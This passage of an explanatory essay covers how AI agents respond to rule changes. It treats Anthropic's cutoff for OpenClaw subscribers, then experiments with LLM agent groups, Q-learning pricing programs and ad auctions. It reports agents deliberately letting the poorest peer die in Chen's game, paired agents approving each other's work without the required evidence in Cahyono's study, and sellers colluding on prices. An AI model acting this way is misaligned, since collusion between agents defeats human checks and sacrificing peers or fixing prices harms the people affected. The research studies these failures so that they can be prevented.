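These anecdotes come from people who enjoy discussing their setups, so we can't use them to estimate how common each choice was. They also mostly describe the direct effect, since each owner was responding to the new price and would probably have done the same if nobody else had changed anything. Second-order effects begin when these choices change conditions for others. For example, an agent that switches from Claude to another provider frees capacity for Claude's remaining customers and adds to the other provider's load.

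Rivals' efforts to attract these owners are well documented. On 27 March, eight days before the cutoff, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face published *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026), a guide to moving OpenClaw agents to open models. The guide suggests asking Claude Code to make the switch, in which case an agent does the work but its owner still makes the decision. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026), an OpenAI employee hinted after the April announcement that the company would welcome the affected users. In May, when Anthropic announced the separate allowance, OpenAI offered new business customers two free months of Codex, its coding agent.

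If enough agents moved, the new providers would face the problem that Anthropic had tried to solve, and might tighten their own limits. This last step of the cascade is plausible, but there is no direct evidence for it. The Decoder asked whether OpenAI could keep its prices if demand rose similarly, and Axios predicted that every provider would eventually abandon unlimited use, but neither report documents a provider tightening its limits because agents had arrived from Claude. A Reddit user quoted by LobsterPack complained that OpenAI charged by the token when agents used its strongest model, even on a $200 plan, but described this as an existing restriction. OpenClaw's guide still lists subscription options from OpenAI and three Chinese providers, so those companies have not stopped agents from using subscriptions, although they may have changed their quotas.

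Repeated changes may also have made owners quicker to switch. In May, Zed told its users that it expected more pricing changes and advertised the ability to change providers without changing editors. Once an owner has set up an agent to use several models, moving a job takes little effort, so the next price change could cause a larger and faster response than the first. Forecasts based on April's behavior would then underestimate the later response, an example of the Lucas critique.

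### What the usage data can show

The best public figures come from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies and counts the tokens. They show a large shift toward Chinese models that began well before April. *China LLM usage tops US for fourth week* (Levi Li, 2026) reported that in the week of 23–29 March, Chinese models handled 9.86 trillion of OpenRouter's 22.7 trillion tokens and American models handled 3.01 trillion. The Chinese total had risen 34 percent that week, so a similar jump after 4 April would not have been unusual.

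Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) also finds a long rise, with Chinese labs' share of the tokens it tracked growing from almost nothing to more than half over the year to mid-April. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, dates the growth "from a small fraction" to the months since March. That timing would fit the rule change much better, but Levi Li's figures put the Chinese share at 43 percent before the rule took effect.

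OpenRouter also ranks the models that OpenClaw agents use. In its May ranking (OpenRouter, 2026), the Chinese model GLM 5 Turbo came first with 885 billion tokens in a month. OpenRouter's *OpenClaw* has a later ranking, from the autumn judging by the models listed. Step 5 Preview, also Chinese, came first in that ranking with 3.03 trillion tokens, and no Claude model was in the top ten.

OpenRouter's counts can't show whether owners of OpenClaw agents abandoned Claude, because agents on a Claude subscription connect to Anthropic directly and never appear in those counts. When the Forrester analyst switched, OpenRouter would have recorded a gain for Kimi and no loss for Claude. Owners who moved to an OpenAI subscription, or who returned to Claude after the rule loosened, would not appear either. No public data isolates the effect of the April change.

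Anthropic could estimate part of the rule's effect from its own records. OpenClaw owners who already paid through the API kept the same prices on 4 April, so the company could compare their use of Claude with subscribers' use before and after that date. The comparison would be flawed because both groups share Anthropic's servers. Heise expected API customers to benefit once the subscribers' agents were gone. If faster service led those customers to use Claude more, the comparison would overstate how much the rule reduced subscribers' use.

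## Experiments that change one rule for a group of language models

With a real rule change like Anthropic's, nobody can see what the same agents would have done without it. In an experiment, researchers set up many groups of LLM agents with the same model, goal and task, and change one rule for only some of the groups. Any difference between the groups' outcomes that isn't due to chance must then come from the rule change.

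This comparison measures the direct and second-order effects together. One way to separate them is to surround a single LLM agent with scripted players whose behavior stays fixed.

### A shared target and five penalties

*Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) tested rules for which agents bear the loss when a group misses its target. Operators need such a rule whenever several agents work on one job. If the job fails, an operator might slow one agent down, cut its budget or shut it off.

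In Chen's benchmark, IABench-CA, three agents hold 12 units of resources between them and have three rounds to contribute a set amount, the threshold, to a common fund. Contributions accumulate across rounds. Every agent still in the game survives if the fund reaches the threshold, and they all die if it is still short after the third round. The rule under test determines who dies after an earlier failed round, and a dead agent's remaining units are lost to the group. The standard prompt told each agent to survive and become the richest.

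Suppose agent A has 1 unit, B has 5, C has 6, and the threshold is 10. This is what each rule does if nobody pays anything in the first round:

| Rule | Who dies | Units left to reach 10 |
|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | Nobody until the end | 12 |
| Random | A, B or C, by lot | 11, 7 or 6 |
| Vote | Whoever gets the most votes | 11, 7 or 6 |
| Poorest | A | 11 |
| Richest | C | 6 |

Under the "poorest" rule, B and C can let A die and still save themselves, since they have 11 units and need 10. This would leave them with 1 unit between them, whereas they could keep 2 if A contributed its unit to the fund.

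The agents are avoiding risk. The rule depends on what each agent has left after paying, so a generous agent can end up the poorest. If B pays 5, C pays 4 and A pays nothing, the fund is one unit short and B, with nothing left, dies. If B or C pays nothing, it is certain to survive the round, because A can never hold more than 1 unit. No agent can fill the fund alone if the other two hold back, because none has 10 units.

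B and C can do this only once. If they also pay nothing in the second round, B, now the poorest agent, dies, and C cannot reach 10 alone.

There are 19 ways to divide 12 units among three agents in whole numbers. Chen combined each with every threshold from 1 to 12, which gives 228 contexts, and ran each context under the five rules with groups from seven models. With four to six repetitions of each combination, this came to 33,924 games.

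### The safest rule depends on the model

The table shows fatality, the average percentage of the three agents that died.

| Model | All or nothing | Random | Vote | Poorest | Richest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41 | 16 | 18 | 48 | 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23 | 40 | 76 | 71 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0 | 15 | 32 | 34 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 13 | 13 | 16 | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 9 | 8 | 15 | 22 |
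| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 18 | 35 | 19 | 42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 21 | 47 | 46 | 58 |

Changing only the rule moved fatality by 22 points for GPT-4.1 nano and 58 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, with the other models in between. Changing only the model moved it by similar amounts, 31 points under the random rule and 68 points under the vote.

Killing the richest agent was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro and the deadliest for four other models. In theory, this rule protects everyone when the richest agent can cover the threshold alone, because paying is its best way to survive. Gemini 3 Pro's groups mostly played this way. In the failed games of GPT-4.1 mini, more than half of the agents' first-round reasoning was about how to avoid finishing as the richest, and payments fell just short. When the richest agent died, the group lost the units it held, 3.7 on average. The survivors still had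 enough to meet the threshold in only a third of these games, compared with 96 percent under the rule that kills the poorest agent. Two thirds of the failures led to a small cascade of further deaths.

The vote produced the widest range of results. With GPT-5.1, 80 percent of first-round payments in failed games were zero, as agents kept their wealth to bargain with. They voted out both rich and poor agents, and each death made the threshold harder to reach. Groups of GPT-4.1 nano agents lost only 8 percent of their members under the same procedure.

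"All or nothing" was the safest rule for six of the seven models, but 41 percent of Gemini 3 Pro's agents died under it, so Chen concludes that no rule is a safe default. Some of the rule's success probably comes from how it works, since it is the only one of the five under which a group can fail twice and lose nobody.

Chen also concludes that killing the poorest is hazardous with every model. The best evidence is that this rule was not clearly the safest for any model in any of the 228 contexts. But it had the highest overall fatality for only two of the seven models. The remaining evidence is a comparison with simulated cooperative players that sometimes make mistakes. These players lost 4 percent of their members under the "poorest" rule and 79 percent under the random one. Claude 3.5 Haiku's groups lost almost the same share under both, 19 and 18 percent, so they did 15 points worse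 than the simulated players under the "poorest" rule and 60 points better under the random one.

Under the "poorest" rule, the poorest agent died in 30 to 87 percent of games, depending on the model. These deaths include ordinary failures as well as deliberate sacrifices, because any failed early round kills the poorest agent. Some were certainly deliberate. One agent wrote, "By contributing 0 this round, I ensure A remains the strictly poorest participant." It planned to contribute 12 units later and win alone, but no agent in that game had more than 10.

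Among OpenAI's three models and Anthropic's two, the newer or larger model lost more agents under every rule except "all or nothing", where most of them lost none. Google's two models showed no clear pattern.

### Naming the loser

To find out why agents let the poorest die, Chen deleted the sentence in the prompt that named the poorest as the one who would die, and left the game unchanged. This test used only GPT-5.1, in 17 contexts. In single-round games, a poorest agent died 81 percent of the time with the sentence and 22 percent of the time without it. Deleting the sentence raised average payments from 29 to 129 percent of the threshold. Fatality fell by only 13 percentage points, partly because one death in a group of three counts as only a third.

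Chen takes this as proof that the naming drives the behavior, since the payoffs were identical. But the deleted sentence also contained information. Without it, the prompts for the "poorest" and "richest" rules were identical, so the agents could not know who would die. A rich agent that only calculated its chances would also hold back when it knew the poorest would die, and pay when it might die itself. The prompt would have to give the same information in another form, such as a formula, to isolate the effect of naming.

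The result does not seem to depend on dramatic language. In three-round games, the poorest died 87 percent of the time with the original prompt and 84 percent with a neutral rewrite. Changing the goal lowered the rate more, to 78 percent when the prompt's only goal was survival and 68 percent when the goal was cooperation. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) also found that, in its shared-resource game, telling agents what to want affected whether they voted to remove a peer, while explaining the rules or the shortage had little effect.

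Hiding the loser's identity worked less well over three rounds, where the poorest agent still died in 65 percent of games. Chen concludes that anonymity only delays the targeting, because agents can infer the rule once they see who dies first, and many did so in their written reasoning. But most of these deaths came in the first round, before agents had seen anyone die. Chen's other explanation, that agents lose little by waiting when two more rounds are to come, fits this timing better. If it is right, anonymity helps mainly when a group has only one round.

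Anonymity also raised fatality by 29 points in three-round games under the "richest" rule, because the richest agents no longer knew they had to pay to save themselves.

A published limit can change behavior in a similar way by becoming a target, though the effect may be small. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026), four agents shared 100 units of computing capacity, with every request capped at 30. Self-interested agents that needed less than 30 never asked for exactly 30 when the prompt left out the cap, but did so in 7 of 256 decisions when the prompt mentioned it. Among agents whose goal was to maximize the group's total welfare, the count rose from 2 to 16. Adding one sentence that told agents to request only what the task needed brought both counts to zero.

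### A poker tournament with a market for code

*House Rules* describes a busier environment, in which LLM agents play in a rated poker tournament, trade code in a marketplace and talk in a public chat. Its researchers varied the rules over 39 runs. Two changes to the marketplace had large effects on the number of purchases in three hours:

| Marketplace rule | Purchases |
|---|---|
| Public reviews, buyers pay sellers | 12.2 |
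| No public reviews | 2.5 |
| Sellers earn money, buyers pay nothing | 32.0 |

The direct effect of removing reviews is that buyers know less about what they are getting. There may also be an indirect effect, because one agent's review of a purchase can no longer persuade the next agent to buy. Sellers may also put less effort into code that nobody will rate. The number of purchases alone doesn't show which of these effects occurred.

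The rise to 32.0 can be explained without interaction between agents, since people also take more of what is free. But the rule creates money with every sale, so two agents could both get richer by buying each other's code whether or not they wanted it. Counting these reciprocal purchases would show whether this happened. It would also help to know how often buyers used the code, because more purchases do not necessarily make a marketplace more useful.

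A scoring rule also affected how agents played poker. When scores depended on finishing position, 19 of 291 agent records (under 7 percent) showed extreme *laddering*. Laddering in poker usually means playing safe to outlast other players and finish higher. Fewer than one such record was expected by chance, but most agents didn't respond to the rule in this extreme way.

The study used only 39 runs to test changes to scoring, reviews, payment, visible identities and the mix of models. Some comparisons probably rest on only a few runs each, although the study also used additional matched controls.

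### Five ways to run the same market

*Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) directly compares the importance of the rule and the model, using a very simple market. Four buyers value an item at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers have costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The best possible result is three trades, with a total gain of 120. Each agent knows its own value or cost and what happened in earlier periods.

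The trading rules were:

- **Call market:** everyone submits a sealed offer, and a fixed procedure matches the highest bids with the lowest asking prices.
- **Continuous auction:** agents arrive one at a time and either accept a standing offer or post their own.
- **Posted offers:** sellers name prices and buyers choose among them.
- **Posted bids:** buyers name prices and sellers choose.
- **Bargaining:** buyers and sellers meet in random pairs, and each makes one proposal.

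Each combination of rule and model had ten markets of five periods each. The table shows gains from trade as a percentage of the maximum.

| Rule | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 | 88.6 |
| Continuous auction | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 | 71.5 |
| Posted offers | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 | 66.5 |
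| Posted bids | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 | 66.2 |
| Bargaining | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 | 56.4 |
| Average | 72.7 | 81.0 | 56.9 | 68.8 | |

The rule averages differ by about 32 points and the model averages by about 24, so the rule looks somewhat more important. But the biggest differences don't show up in the averages. If the call market were replaced with the continuous auction, Gemini's markets would lose 65 points and Claude's would gain 18, so someone who tested the switch on only one model could get even the direction wrong for the other.

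Some of these differences would appear with any agents, because the rules limit the possible gains. Random pairing often puts a buyer with a seller whose costs are too high. Even if every pair that could profit did trade, the bargaining markets would average only about 84 percent of the maximum gain. Gemini's markets came close to this limit, so nearly all of their shortfall came from the pairing. Claude's markets were 51 percentage points below it, which means many pairs failed to agree on a trade that would have benefited both.

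In the posted-price markets, buyers received 83.7 percent of the gains when sellers named the prices but only 14.3 percent when buyers named them. A rule-setter who let sellers name prices to help them would have hurt them instead.

Chupilkin suggests that the side naming prices made its offers attractive so that the other side would accept. Each seller may have cut its price because it expected the other three to undercut it, which would be a second-order effect. Or the models may tend to make generous offers even without competition. Repeating the experiment with a single seller would help distinguish these explanations.

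### Which results carry over to other models

The choice of model also matters when agents work as a team. Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026), in *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, modeled teams of LLM agents on seven historical governments. One design, based on China's Tang dynasty, had a reviewer that could send plans back for revision. It completed 88.2 percent of tasks with MiniMax M2.5 and 27.2 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. This was the best result for MiniMax and the worst for Gemini. The designs differ in the number of agents, their roles and their instructions, so the experiment doesn't show whether any one rule caused the gap.

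Rules that work on people may also fail on LLM agents. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), letting players punish each other did not raise cooperation among the agents at any model size tested, although it does among people.

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) reports an encouraging exception. It studied *matching* rules, which pair participants according to their stated preferences, and found that they worked as designed, more consistently than with people. The best of these rules are *strategy-proof*, meaning that each participant does best by stating its true preferences, whatever the others do. An agent under such a rule has no reason to guess how others will respond, which may be why these rules work so well with language models. Most of the trouble in Chen's game came from that kind of guessing.

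For other rules, the safest course is to test them on the models that will be subject to them. The position paper *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* argues that researchers should evaluate a model together with the rules it operates under. Chen recommends repeating the test after any change to the model, the prompt or the rule. This would be hard on an open platform, where each agent's owner chooses its model. When OpenClaw owners moved their agents from Claude to cheaper models in April, they changed the population that Moltbook's rules applied to, so the same posting limit might have had a different effect in May than in March.

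One test per model is also too few. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of a town with ten agents, which was run only once per model. With Grok 4.1 Fast, all ten agents died within four days, while with Gemini 3 Flash, all ten were alive after fifteen. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the town and ran it many times, they found large differences between runs with the same rules and type of model.

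### From small games to a live platform

Chen's groups had three agents and Chupilkin's markets had eight, while more than 100,000 agents were active on Moltbook in its busiest week. Group size could change the results in either direction. In a large group, one agent's payment makes little difference to the total, so each agent has more reason to hold back. But losing one agent out of thousands would hardly affect the rest, so a single failure would be less likely to start a cascade.

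The games also leave out much of what happens on a real platform. Chen's agents could not talk to each other or form alliances, and every agent in a group ran on the same model. Death was the only penalty, whereas a real operator would usually slow an agent down or charge it more. An agent that expects to survive a penalty may take more risks.

All the models that Chen and Chupilkin tested had newer successors by late 2026. The results varied so much between models that the specific numbers probably won't hold for the new ones. The broader finding that one rule can affect different models very differently is much more likely to hold, since it appeared in both experiments despite their different tasks.

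Every group in these experiments started under its rule and kept it to the end, which is the biggest difference from a real rule change. When a platform changes a rule, its agents still have memories and habits from the old one. In *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), pairs of agents learned, while a reward encouraged it, to approve each other's work without the evidence that their instructions required. After a notice that the reward had ended, both agents still approved in 56 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model. Wiping their memories stopped this in every pair.

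Agents sometimes drop old habits quickly. In the road experiment, they changed their behavior in the next round after the new warning. The two groups may have differed because the warning gave drivers a new reason to change roads or stay put, while the end of a reward gave Cahyono's agents no strong reason to stop what they were doing. When Cahyono removed the original obstacle, so that agents could send each other the full evidence, the agents immediately went back to checking it properly.

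Cahyono's method would also suit larger groups. It saves a group's full history at one moment and continues copies of it under different conditions, so researchers can compare each group with itself. They could let a few hundred agents settle under one price or rate limit, save and copy that state, and change the rule in half of the copies. They would then see both the transition and each group's final state.

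## A marketplace rule that rewards price cuts, tested on learning algorithms

Online sellers were using automatic pricing long before LLM agents existed. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues note in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that more than a third of vendors in a 2015 sample of Amazon's best-selling items used it. Some pricing programs follow fixed instructions, such as undercutting the cheapest rival by a cent. Others learn by trial and error, and in simulations they often learn to keep prices high. A marketplace may be able to counter this by changing how much a seller gains from a price cut.

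### How a pricing program learns

Calvano and colleagues used *Q-learning*, a simple method from 1989 that stores what it has learned in a table. In their main experiment, two seller programs repeatedly and simultaneously choose one of 15 prices each, after seeing both prices from the previous period. Each program's table has a row for each of the 225 possible pairs of previous prices and a column for each price it could charge now. Each cell holds an estimate, Q, of all the profit that would follow from charging that price in that situation.

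After every period, the program corrects the one cell it has just used:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × best next Q)

"Best next Q" is the highest estimate in the row for the new pair of prices. The learning rate α sets how far each new result moves the estimate, and δ sets how much a future profit counts compared with the same profit now. For example, with α = 0.15, δ = 0.95, an old estimate of 5.00, a profit of 0.30 and a best next estimate of 5.20, the new result is 0.30 + 0.95 × 5.20 = 5.24. The estimate moves 15% of the way from 5.00 to 5.24, which brings it to about 5.04.

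The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes it tries one at random. It does this constantly at first and almost never by the end. The formula contains no instruction to cooperate. The rival's price matters only because it affects the program's profit and helps determine which row comes next.

The two products differ a little, so the more expensive seller keeps some customers. Each unit costs 1 to supply. The competitive price is about 1.47, where neither seller could earn more in a single period by changing its price alone. A monopolist owning both products would charge about 1.93. Calvano and colleagues measure where the programs end up between these extremes with

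Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N),

where π is a seller's average profit once prices have settled, π_N is its profit under competition and π_M is its profit under monopoly. Δ is 0 for full competition and 1 for full monopoly.

The study covered 10,000 combinations of learning rate and how fast random experimentation fades, with 1,000 runs of each. Average Δ was between 70 and 90 percent for every combination. In the one studied most closely, it was 85 percent with two sellers, 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four. A small part of Δ may not reflect collusion, because the 15 available prices don't include the exact competitive price, and rounding up to the next one would by itself give a Δ of about 12 percent.

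### What happens after a price cut

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because a program that has learned badly may also charge too much. Economists usually also require a threat, so that a seller who undercuts the others can expect to end up worse off.

To look for one, Calvano and colleagues took pairs of programs that had settled down and forced one program in each pair to cut its price for a single period. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program cut its own price in the next period by about 13 percent, to roughly 1.54. The two then raised their prices gradually, in most cases finishing within five to seven periods of the forced cut. The cut was unprofitable overall in more than 95 percent of cases, typically costing the program that made it 3 to 4 percent of its discounted profits.

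After a small forced cut, both programs went even lower in the next period before their prices recovered, which looks much more like a price war than a drift back to earlier prices. Other tests used programs that the threat of a price war would do little to deter. With δ at 0.35, Δ dropped to 16 percent, and it was also small when the programs had no memory of past prices and so could not punish a price cut.

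Researchers still dispute the interpretation. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic Collusion*, a reply to Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, that the outcome depends on how a program explores. The programs in the other study explored mechanically, while theirs tried prices at random, which they maintain leads to genuine collusion. The dispute matters to rule designers because removing the threat of punishment won't help much if prices are high for some other reason.

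### Long training and identical programs

The most obvious objection is that the programs take too long to settle. At a moderate setting, they needed an average of 850,000 periods. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) notes that German fuel stations, where other researchers have linked pricing software to higher margins, change prices about once an hour. At that pace, 850,000 periods would take 97 years.

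Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise well before the programs settle, and that firms could train them in a simulation first. To test how well such training carries over, they gave trained programs new partners. Δ immediately fell from 85 to about 20 percent, so most of what the programs had learned worked only with the old partner. It then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time, but if prices change hourly, even that could take years. Faster methods may be a better answer, since *Convergence to collusion* found that more advanced programs learned to collude much faster in the same market, though only in some runs. LLM agents are a separate case because they are already trained.

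Another problem is that both sellers ran the same kind of program. The critical review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) describes a test that paired Q-learning with a related algorithm that uses a neural network and learns faster. The faster program exploited the slower one instead of colluding with it. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that markets with different kinds of programs need more study. But real sellers may use the same software, which would make this problem less serious.

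### Showing buyers only the cheaper seller

*Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2020) puts Q-learning sellers in almost the same market and changes the marketplace's rules. Under its simple rule, some or all buyers see only the cheapest seller. Shopping sites do something similar with the "buy box", the part of a page that promotes one seller's offer. *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (Brero, Lepore and colleagues, 2022) treats the rules as designs for such a box.

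The rule's direct effect is to make price cuts more attractive. If the rival's price doesn't change, a seller who undercuts it now wins every buyer who sees only one offer, though the rival will probably respond.

Suppose two sellers charge the same high price, and each day the marketplace picks one at random to show to everyone. If that slot earns 100 a day, each seller averages 50. A seller that undercuts by a cent earns 100 today, but its rival then starts a price war and neither earns anything after that. With δ = 0.95, an income of 50 a day is worth 50/(1 − 0.95) = 1,000 in total, far more than the 100 from undercutting. Undercutting pays only if δ is below 0.5. The rule makes undercutting more profitable today, but it also makes the price war more damaging, because the seller that loses the slot no longer keeps any customers.

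If the sellers continue to collude, theory predicts that the rule hurts buyers. Prices fall slightly, because a cartel displaying only one product no longer has to worry about that product taking sales from its others. But buyers lose the choice between products, and in the model this loss always outweighs the gain from lower prices. If the sellers were already competing, the rule would push prices down to cost, and buyers would gain as long as it hid no more than about 63 percent of the products.

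### Rewarding past price cuts

Johnson and colleagues' other rule gives a seller a lasting advantage for having been cheap:

1. At the start, the cheapest seller gets the slot.
2. It keeps the slot in the next period if it hasn't raised its price and no rival undercuts it by more than a fixed cushion.
3. If it breaks either condition, the slot goes to whichever seller is cheapest, and that seller gets the advantage.

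This weakens the punishment that supports collusion. A rival can no longer punish a price cut by pricing a cent lower. It has to undercut by more than the cushion, which is impossible if the cushion is large enough.

In the experiments the lowest possible price was 1 and the cushion was 0.30, so no rival could displace a seller charging 1.30. Under the paper's demand formula, with fairly distinct products, a seller alone in the slot at 1.30 earns about 0.283 per potential buyer. Two colluding sellers who share the slot at the cartel's best price, about 1.80, earn 0.276 each. Each would therefore rather take the slot and keep it than share it, no matter how much it values future profits. Only one seller can hold the slot alone, so no agreement to share it can last, and in theory competition for the slot drives the price down to cost.

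The economics journal *Econometrica* published a revised version in 2023, in which Johnson and colleagues explain that the more sophisticated rules stop programs from rotating demand among themselves and splitting the profits.

### Prices and buyers' gains

The experiments used two markets, one with fairly distinct products (competitive price 1.47, collusive price 1.93) and one with close substitutes (competitive price 1.10, collusive price 1.89). "Buyers' benefit" means consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, including the value of having a choice. These are the 2020 results for two sellers, with prices under the two rules calculated from the reported percentage changes.

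| Rule | Price, distinct products | Buyers' benefit | Price, close substitutes | Buyers' benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.68 | – | 1.74 | – |
| Show only the cheapest | about 1.56 | −7% | about 1.60 | +35% |
| Also reward past cuts | about 1.38 | +25% | about 1.48 | +75% |

The simple rule lowered prices by similar amounts in both markets. It helped buyers in the market for close substitutes, where losing access to one product mattered little, but hurt them in the other market. A mild version of the rule could raise prices in the market for close substitutes. As the share of buyers who saw only the cheapest seller grew, prices rose until that share reached about a third, then started to fall.

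Rewarding past cuts worked better in both markets. With distinct products, the price fell below the normal competitive level because sellers competed for the slot as well as for individual buyers. With close substitutes, the price stayed far above that level. This may be partly because the cushion was too small. According to the paper's theory, that market needed a cushion of slightly more than 0.40 to rule out collusion.

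The comparison somewhat overstates this rule's advantage. Its results come from the settings that worked best, in which 96 or 99 percent of buyers saw one seller, while the simple rule was applied to every buyer. When the marketplace applied the past-cuts rule to every buyer, much of the gain disappeared. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the programs had trouble learning. A seller without the slot then earned nothing at a wide range of prices, so it couldn't learn from its experiments which price was better. A cushion that was too large caused similar trouble, although in theory it should have done no harm.

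A fairer test fixes the share at 70 percent and varies how the programs learn, again over 10,000 combinations. The table gives the percentage of combinations in which buyers gained.

| Market | Show only the cheapest | Also reward past cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Two sellers, distinct products | 13% | 68% |
| Two sellers, close substitutes | 83% | 80% |
| Three sellers, distinct products | 0% | 98% |

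The past-cuts rule is the safer choice, but with two sellers it still failed to help buyers in a fifth to a third of cases. A marketplace doesn't control how its sellers' programs learn, so it can't be sure of avoiding those cases.

The programs in Johnson and colleagues' main tests saw only past prices and didn't know which seller held the advantage. When the researchers gave them that information, the largest gain for buyers of distinct products rose from 25 to 50 percent. They conclude that a marketplace may want to tell sellers clearly how its rule works, so that sellers can build programs that keep track of it. Lucas favored announced rules because they make responses easier to predict, and here the announcement might also improve the result.

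Marketplaces may not want to adopt such a rule, because many take a percentage of sales and both rules reduced revenue per shopper in these experiments. To break even under the past-cuts rule, a marketplace selling distinct products would need 2 percent more shoppers for every 1 percent increase in buyers' benefit. With close substitutes, it would need only 0.3 percent more. In a supplement to the published version, Johnson and colleagues show that the rule can raise a marketplace's income from commissions if the cartel's prices were high enough to reduce total revenue.

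Like the LLM groups in the previous experiments, these programs ran under the rule from the start, so none had learned to collude before it applied. Calvano's programs adapted to new partners even after they had stopped experimenting, so a pair that already colludes might also adapt to a new rule, but it could do so by settling on a different way of colluding.

### Learning bidders and a change of auction format

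Auctions are a useful comparison because real advertising exchanges have changed their rules while automated bidders were using them. When someone opens a web page, an exchange can auction the advertising space on it within milliseconds. In a *second-price auction*, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so bidders do best by bidding what the space is worth to them. In a *first-price auction*, the winner pays its own bid, so bidders should bid somewhat less than the space is worth to them, a practice called *shading*.

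Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, tested two Q-learning bidders in first-price and second-price auctions. Each bidder valued the item at 1 and could bid from 0.05 to 0.95. Standard theory for a single auction predicts a price of 0.95 in both formats. After a million auctions, the average price was 0.95 in the second-price format and only 0.24 in the first-price format.

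These bidders kept no record of past bids, so they couldn't have punished each other as the algorithms in Calvano's market did. Banchio and Skrzypacz explain the low bids differently. Suppose both bid 0.30 until one tries 0.40 and starts to win every time. The other eventually moves up to 0.40 too. Now they split the wins again but pay more for them, while their old estimates still show 0.30 as a good bid, so both tend to go back to it. In a second-price auction, the winner's own bid doesn't affect the price it pays, so there is no similar tendency to return to lower bids.

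A small rule change raised bids close to the competitive level. Bidders were shown the lowest bid that would have won, so they could update their estimates for every possible bid at once and see that 0.30 would have lost to 0.40. Google began giving bidders this information in 2019, when it moved its display advertising auctions to the first-price format.

Other simulations suggest that the gap between formats depends heavily on the setup. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) found that the low bids depend on the values the programs start with. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) found almost no average difference between formats with basic Q-learning, and the number of bidders mattered much more than the format. The second-price format earned more with two other learning methods, while the first-price format earned more with programs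 that spread a budget over many auctions.

*Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions* (Goke, Weintraub and colleagues, 2021) studied a real exchange run by Xandr, where groups of websites switched from second-price to first-price auctions on four dates. These switches made good natural experiments. The researchers compared the price per advertisement sold at sites that had switched with the price at sites that hadn't. They then repeated the comparison with more weight on sites whose earlier prices had followed a similar path.

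| Switch | Sites | Jump in price, standard comparison | Jump, reweighted | What followed in the reweighted estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 160 | 73% | 43% | Prices stayed higher |
| September 2019 | 44 | 34% | 25% | Mostly gone after about 10 weeks |
| April 2020 | 15 | 41% | 25% | Mostly gone after about 15 weeks |
| June 2020 | 1 | 63% | None clear | Too noisy to tell |

Goke and colleagues think that many bidders didn't shade their bids enough at first and then learned to. If everyone had adjusted correctly on the first day, the price would have moved straight to its new level and stayed there. Two findings fit this explanation. In three of the four switches, the price rose less for bidders who used the exchange's own bidding algorithm than for the others. The increase also lasted longest after the earliest switch, when bidders presumably had the least experience with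 first-price auctions. But that switch was also by far the largest, so the finding that prices came back down rests mainly on two smaller ones.

In the month after the September 2019 switch, the price per advertisement at those 44 websites rose by 21 percent, but they sold 43 percent fewer advertisements and their revenue fell by 31 percent. Revenue at the comparison sites rose by 29 percent over the same period.

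Bidders could also have moved spending from one group of sites to the other, which would distort the comparison. The researchers think this effect was small because the two groups mostly served different countries. Their data contain daily totals rather than individual bids, and advertisers choose the settings for their bidding programs, so it is unclear how much of the adjustment came from the software learning and how much from people changing the settings.

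Switching from second-price to first-price auctions lowered prices in the simulation but raised them on the exchange, at least at first. Banchio and Skrzypacz's programs learned each format from scratch, while Xandr's bidders were used to bidding their full value, which is expensive in a first-price auction. A simulation that switched formats partway through could reproduce this, but it would need to run for a long time after the switch. Anyone who judged the exchange's 2019 or 2020 changes after a month would probably have concluded that first-price auctions raise prices permanently.

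## A ban on collusion among language-model sellers, with and without enforcement

Q-learning sellers can need hundreds of thousands of periods to settle on high prices. LLM agents can do so within a few hundred because they start with considerable knowledge of how markets work. They can also read instructions, so a platform could try telling them not to collude.

### Sellers that avoid price wars

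Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, gave the first main demonstration of collusion among language-model sellers. They put two GPT-4 agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues used, where the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. In each period, each agent received up to 100 periods of past prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written for itself, then set a price. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

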